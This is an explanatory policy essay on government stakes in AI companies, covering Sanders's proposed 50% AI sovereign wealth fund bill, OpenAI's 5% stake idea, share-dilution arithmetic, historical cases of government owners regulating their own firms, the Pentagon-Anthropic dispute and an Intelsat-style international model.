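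Texas went further in 2025 by letting companies based in the state limit proposals to shareholders who own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares and have held it for six months. These shareholders must also solicit the holders of two-thirds of the voting power, which at a large company means an expensive campaign. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so it could adopt these limits.

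The federal thresholds that the SEC adopted in 2020 are much lower in dollars but require a longer wait. To submit a proposal, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of stock for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three. Someone who bought 302 Anthropic shares in the offering would qualify in November 2027, probably in time for the 2028 annual meeting. Someone who bought 25 would have to wait until November 2029 to propose a report on the AI-accelerated research that the company disclosed before the offering.

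## Would a government stake in AI companies strengthen oversight?

A government can pass a law that makes an AI company hand over half its shares, while a small shareholder may have to wait years to ask the company for a report. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the United States to pass such a law for every large AI company. OpenAI has reportedly suggested a voluntary gift of 5%, and President Trump has said he might take stakes too. All of these plans would give the public some of AI's profits, but only Sanders has specified who would vote the shares.

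### Who would cast the votes?

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, came before the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Each company would issue new shares to a fund in the Treasury. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote those shares and choose the fund's representatives on company boards.

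The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. The president would have to choose from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader for four seats and by the Speaker of the House for three. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, could own no AI stock, and could lose their jobs only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

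These rules give the commission less independence than they seem to. The majority leader and the Speaker often belong to the president's party. The bill does not stagger the terms, so one president could fill all seven seats at about the same time. The protection against dismissal may also prove weak. In 2025, Trump dismissed members of several commissions with similar protection, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued.

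The Financial Times first reported OpenAI's idea in early July. OpenAI would donate a 5% stake to a public wealth fund, but nobody had decided what voting rights the shares would carry, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). None of the other developers had agreed to take part.

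A 5% stake would give the government little control over OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. Anthropic shares bought on the stock market would also give it little control, since the founders and the trust would still choose the board.

Within the Trump administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted to put AI shares into investment accounts for children called "Trump Accounts", while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*). Private fund managers might vote the shares under Bessent's plan, and federal officials might vote them under Lutnick's.

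| Proposal | Stake | Who would vote the shares | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Seven commissioners | With a Senate committee |
| OpenAI's idea | 5% | Undecided | Early talks in July, no agreement announced by October |
| Trump's remarks | Unspecified | Undecided | "I might", he said on 28 September |

Sanders's bill has little chance of passing for now. In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed a single sponsor and no action after the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it became law, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

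The voluntary plans are vaguer. In an interview with TIME, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI companies but left open taking shares in them (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. A deal with any of the developers would probably need an act of Congress (Axios, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

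### How many new shares make half?

If a company with 100 shares issues 50 new ones to a fund, it then has 150 shares and the fund owns a third of them. The fund owns half only if the company issues 100. In general, a company with S shares that wants to give a fund a fraction f of the total has to issue

S × f / (1 − f)

new shares. For OpenAI's 5%, this is about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

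People often describe Sanders's plan as a "50% tax" paid in stock, which for a company with 100 shares could mean issuing either 50 new shares or 100. The bill requires 100, because the fund must receive only new shares and end up with half of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, uses the same example. An investor who owned 10% of the company would own 5% afterwards. The company receives no money for the new shares, so each old share should lose about half its value.

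Whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number so that the fund's stake was not diluted. A company that paid too little would owe extra shares calculated on a 60% stake, which would give the fund a majority.

The fund would also receive half of every class of stock, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. Meta would first have to split its AI business from the rest of the company within 90 days. If the new AI company had the same share classes as Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from about 60% to about 30%.

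The results could be strange at Anthropic, for example. Read literally, the bill would require the company to issue the fund a second Class F share, to match the founders', and a second Class T share, to match the trust's. If the two Class F shares split that class's votes evenly, the fund would hold exactly half of the general vote. It would also hold half of the Class T votes, so the trust could no longer elect a director whom the fund opposed. The bill would thus weaken both the founders and the trust, which is the one body at Anthropic whose members have no financial interest in the company.

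### What could the commission stop?

Sanders presents the stake mainly as a way for the commission to use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). In an earlier essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he promised the government "equal representation" on each company's board.

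A government with half the seats on an AI company's board could block only decisions that need the board's approval. If managers could release a model without that approval, the government's directors could not stop a dangerous release on their own. On a board of ten, a motion to halt it could fail by five votes to five.

The fund would usually have more power than this, because it would always vote and some other shareholders would not. If the others cast 80% of their votes, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56%. That would be enough to fill every seat at a company with one class of stock and ordinary board elections. The bill directs the commission to elect as many representatives as its shares allow. The commission could then dismiss a reckless chief executive or require the board to approve each release.

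Access to information may be an even greater benefit. Before a release, government directors could question the safety staff and read the audits promised in the White House accord. No public authority now has a right to see those audits. The bill also lets government directors put public safety ahead of profit, and it protects the whole board from lawsuits over such decisions.

Supporters also argue that oversight should be democratic, because the public will live with the consequences of advanced AI but did not elect Zuckerberg or Anthropic's trustees. The commissioners would answer to elected politicians, but citizens' influence over the companies would be indirect. Citizens vote for a president and senators, who would choose commissioners, who would choose directors, who would supervise managers. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so citizens could at least check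 its record.

The bill would bar the commission from voting in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival AI companies, which could undo much of the bill's value for safety. The rule is meant to stop the government from fixing prices through its holdings. But an owner of half of every developer could slow the race by asking all of them to pause together, and a company might well argue in court that the rule forbids this because a joint pause would affect how they compete. American Action Forum considers the rule hard to enforce anyway, because the government's directors at every company would share the same goals.

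The government can already delay models without owning shares. OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in late June, and Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. The June order to Anthropic took two models off the market within hours. A stake would add a permanent seat inside the company, giving the government a better chance of learning about a danger before anyone outside does.

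### An owner that gains from growth

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it restrains the company. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would put $60 billion of the government's money at risk and give it a reason to help the company grow (Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026)). Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the federal government cannot stay neutral towards a company it partly owns while also buying from, taxing and investigating it (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

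The conflict grows with the size of the stake. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If a long pause in releases cut the value of the AI companies by 10%, the fund would lose about $700 billion.

| | 50% stakes | 5% stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the public fund | $7 trillion | $700 billion |
| Yearly payment per person, at 5% of the fund | About $1,030 | About $103 |
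| Loss to the fund from a 10% fall | $700 billion | $70 billion |
| Cut in each person's yearly payment | About $103 | About $10 |

A politician who supported the pause would have to explain a $400 cut to a family of four. With 5% stakes, the cut would be about $40, which few voters would notice.

The payments would also create pressure for profits. The bill lets Congress draw 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, but the withdrawal cannot force the fund to sell shares. If the fund kept all its stock, the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would receive only half of those dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, more than the roughly $630 billion that all S&P 500 companies together paid in 2024. Young AI companies spend most of what they earn on computing power and could not pay nearly that much, so the commissioners would face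 demands either to sell shares or to push the companies for much more revenue.

By the earlier formula for purely selfish owners, Americans would accept worldwide harm of up to about 24 times the gain if they shared all of the profit, about 12 times if a public fund held half of it for them, and 1.2 times if the fund held 5%. A government that mainly wants safety should therefore seek many votes but only a small share of the profit.

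### Evidence from power plants and reactors

The best statistical evidence on whether governments regulate government property more leniently comes from pollution control. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared government-owned and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. Government-owned power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to violate the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to commit serious violations. Regulators were 20% less likely to fine them for a violation. Government-owned water utilities had 14% more health violations under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and regulators were slightly less likely to take formal action against them.

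Most of these plants and utilities belonged to cities or other local bodies, while state or federal agencies enforced the rules. The regulators were lenient even though they had no share in the profits. Konisky and Teodoro attribute this leniency partly to politics. A fine on a city falls on its taxpayers, so it deters the managers less, and a city's officials can appeal to other politicians for relief. A federal fund that owned half of an AI company would have the same advantages, and the regulator would work for the same government as the owner. But public and private utilities differ in many ways, and a city cannot close its waterworks when compliance gets too expensive, so ownership may not account for the whole difference.

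From 1954, the law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s its own researchers raised the estimate to as many as 45,000, but the AEC did not publish the new figure, and the public learned of it only in 1973. At hearings on emergency cooling systems around the same time, several of the AEC's own experts testified that the safety rules were inadequate. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

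Private utilities owned most of the civilian reactors, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no profits to protect. Its officials were still lenient because their success depended on the industry's growth. A government that wants to beat China in AI can have the same bias without owning shares in AI companies. But the AEC did own the plants that made nuclear weapons, which did not need licences from its safety staff. Those plants contaminated large areas, and cleaning them up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Wartime haste and secrecy explain part of the damage, but a military AI project would probably involve both.

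Government ownership can get blamed for oversight failures that have other causes. The US car safety agency decided in 2007, and again in 2010, not to investigate General Motors airbags that had failed to inflate. GM later linked the faulty ignition switches responsible to 124 deaths. The US Treasury owned most of GM in 2010 but had no shares until 2009, so a desire to protect its investment can't explain the 2007 decision.

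Norway has shown that a state can own a company and still regulate it firmly. The state holds about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, formerly Statoil, and a separate agency oversees offshore safety. After a gas blowout at Statoil's Snorre A platform in 2004, the agency found 28 breaches of the rules, and the company paid a fine of 80 million kroner. This case suggests that separating the owner from the regulator can work, at least in a country where ministers are used to leaving regulators alone, but it doesn't establish that the agency treats Equinor as strictly as private companies.

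### Stakes with few votes

Governments have sometimes avoided the conflict by giving up voting rights. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks. It received preferred shares, which paid a dividend but carried no vote on ordinary matters. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could elect two directors.

This arrangement kept officials out of lending decisions, but it also left the Treasury unable to object when banks took more risk. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) found that banks approved for the money shifted towards riskier loans and securities, compared with similar banks that applied but were not approved. Bankers who expected the government to rescue them again had less reason to be careful. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to bail out a failing AI company, but Congress could still find the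 money elsewhere, especially if every voter were a part-owner.

The government's 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel does little to restrain the company's managers. Under the 2025 agreement, the government has no board seat and must vote with the board on most questions. A similar deal with an AI developer would give the public some of the profit, but it would be slightly worse for oversight than having no stake, because it would add to the managers' votes.

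The United States chose nearly the opposite design for US Steel. When the government approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025, it received a golden share that gives it a say over plant closures but no claim on profits (IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) lists this among the government's existing stakes). Within months, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois. Lutnick objected, and the company reversed the plan.

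A golden share for AI could work just as quickly, and the government would lose nothing by using it. But in the steel case, the administration used its power to protect jobs in a politically important region. A president with a similar share in OpenAI might use it to keep a data centre open or punish an unfriendly executive. The charter would have to limit the share to defined safety decisions, such as delaying a release after a failed test.

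Norway's other large public owner, its $2 trillion sovereign wealth fund, votes its shares openly and has little power. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed stock, invests only abroad and may hold at most 10% of the votes in any company. Five days before a shareholder meeting, it announces how it will vote so that other investors can take its views into account. In 2024 it supported a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI, which failed with about 37% of the vote. In 2025 it opposed Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package at Tesla, but more than 75% of the votes approved it.

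The fund's small stakes and foreign investments prevent most conflicts with Norwegian regulators, but its financial interests have still conflicted with its ethical rules. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the rules under which the fund sells its shares in certain companies on ethical grounds, after ministers warned that they might force it to sell large American technology stocks. Norway does not regulate those companies or depend on any one of them, whereas Congress would find it much harder to act against companies that paid for its voters' dividends.

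A government could give its rights to profits and its rights to control to different bodies. PYMNTS describes one proposal for a separate public fund with limited votes and strong barriers against political control. A fund could instead hold only non-voting shares, while an independent safety agency held a golden share with no right to profits. The agency's budget would then not grow with the company's revenue, although the budget of the politicians who appointed its officials still might.

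### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The examples so far assume that the government wants more caution than the company does, but in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company wanted stricter limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios (2026) notes that the United States usually reserves treatment like this designation and the June export controls for foreign adversaries. The same article reports on an interview in which Trump said he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat.

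Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

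The government could hurt Anthropic's business, but it had to do so publicly, and judges could review its reasons. If it had controlled Anthropic's board, it could have tried to remove the limits from inside. New directors could have replaced the chief executive or told managers to change the company's usage policy. The change would officially have been Anthropic's own decision, so the company would have had no reason to sue.

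Other shareholders might have tried to sue instead, but under Sanders's bill the directors could have answered that they were advancing public safety, one of the five goals that protect them from liability. The bill reserves one of the seven commission seats for a representative of "public safety or national security interests", so the commission might well treat military needs as a safety matter. The legal protection that would let directors stop a dangerous model could also let them give the military an unrestricted model.

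The commission would not have to obey the Pentagon. Four commissioners who opposed mass surveillance could have backed Anthropic's limits more effectively than its founders did, because the government would have been arguing with its own appointees. But they would have had to resist a president who had nominated them and was openly hostile to the company. Trump's opinion of Anthropic changed quickly. He called it a past threat in June and had dinner with its chief executive in September, but commissioners he chose in June could have stayed in office until 2031.

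On the capture test, the fewest people needed to control a developer would rise from one at Meta or three at Anthropic to four commissioners. But the same four people would control every large developer. A captured commission could remove the safeguards at all of them, whereas a founder who lost his judgement could misuse only one company's models. Bostrom's "dual veto" would also disappear, because it depends on the company and the government being independent of each other.

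### An Intelsat for AGI

Several governments could own an AI developer together, so that none could capture it alone. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explore this in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Its members invested money, shared the revenue and received votes roughly in proportion to their investment.

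The United States accepted partners in Intelsat although it was far ahead in satellite technology. In return, it got their money, their business and a single global system under American leadership. An AI version might attract allies that would otherwise build their own models, and it would give people outside the United States a say they would not have in a purely national project. Bostrom doubts that governments could set up such a body quickly enough. Intelsat began under interim agreements in 1964 and launched its first satellite the next year, but its permanent rules did not take effect until 1973.

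Those rules gave America less power over time. In 1964, the American company Comsat had 61% of the votes, and an important decision needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat could block anything but could not decide alone. The 1973 rules capped each member's share of the votes at 40%, and an important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three members, regardless of how many votes they held.

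Suppose an AI project used the 1973 rules, with the United States holding 40% of the votes and twelve partners holding 5% each. The effect of a disagreement would depend on what happens if no decision passes.

| If no decision passes | Votes needed to change this | Who can keep a risky run going? |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | The US and six partners, or ten partners without the US, can stop it | The US and any three partners |
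| Training stops | The US and six partners, or ten partners without the US, can continue it | Only a group large enough to pass a decision |

If training continues by default, the United States and three partners could keep a dangerous training run going even if the other nine wanted to stop it. Seven partners could end the run despite American support if permission has to be renewed. Deadlock therefore helps safety only when training needs regular approval. Even then, a government that disliked the project for reasons other than safety could use its vote to demand concessions.

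Weighting votes by investment could also favour the wrong members. In Intelsat, a country's investment followed its use of the satellites, so the heaviest users had the most votes. This worked well for telephone calls because a bad decision mostly hurt the people who had paid for the service. In an AI project, the heaviest users would gain the most from a fast release, while countries that used the models little would have far fewer votes but share the danger. The members could weight votes by investment for budgets and prices but give each member one vote on whether to pause.

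Intelsat's members also never had to worry that the host country would seize a satellite and use it against them. But if the AI project's data centres were all in the United States, the American government could keep running the models after losing a vote. Splitting the weights between countries would make this harder, but several governments would have to cooperate each time anyone used the model, and a dispute between them could shut down AI systems in hospitals as easily as those in weapons.
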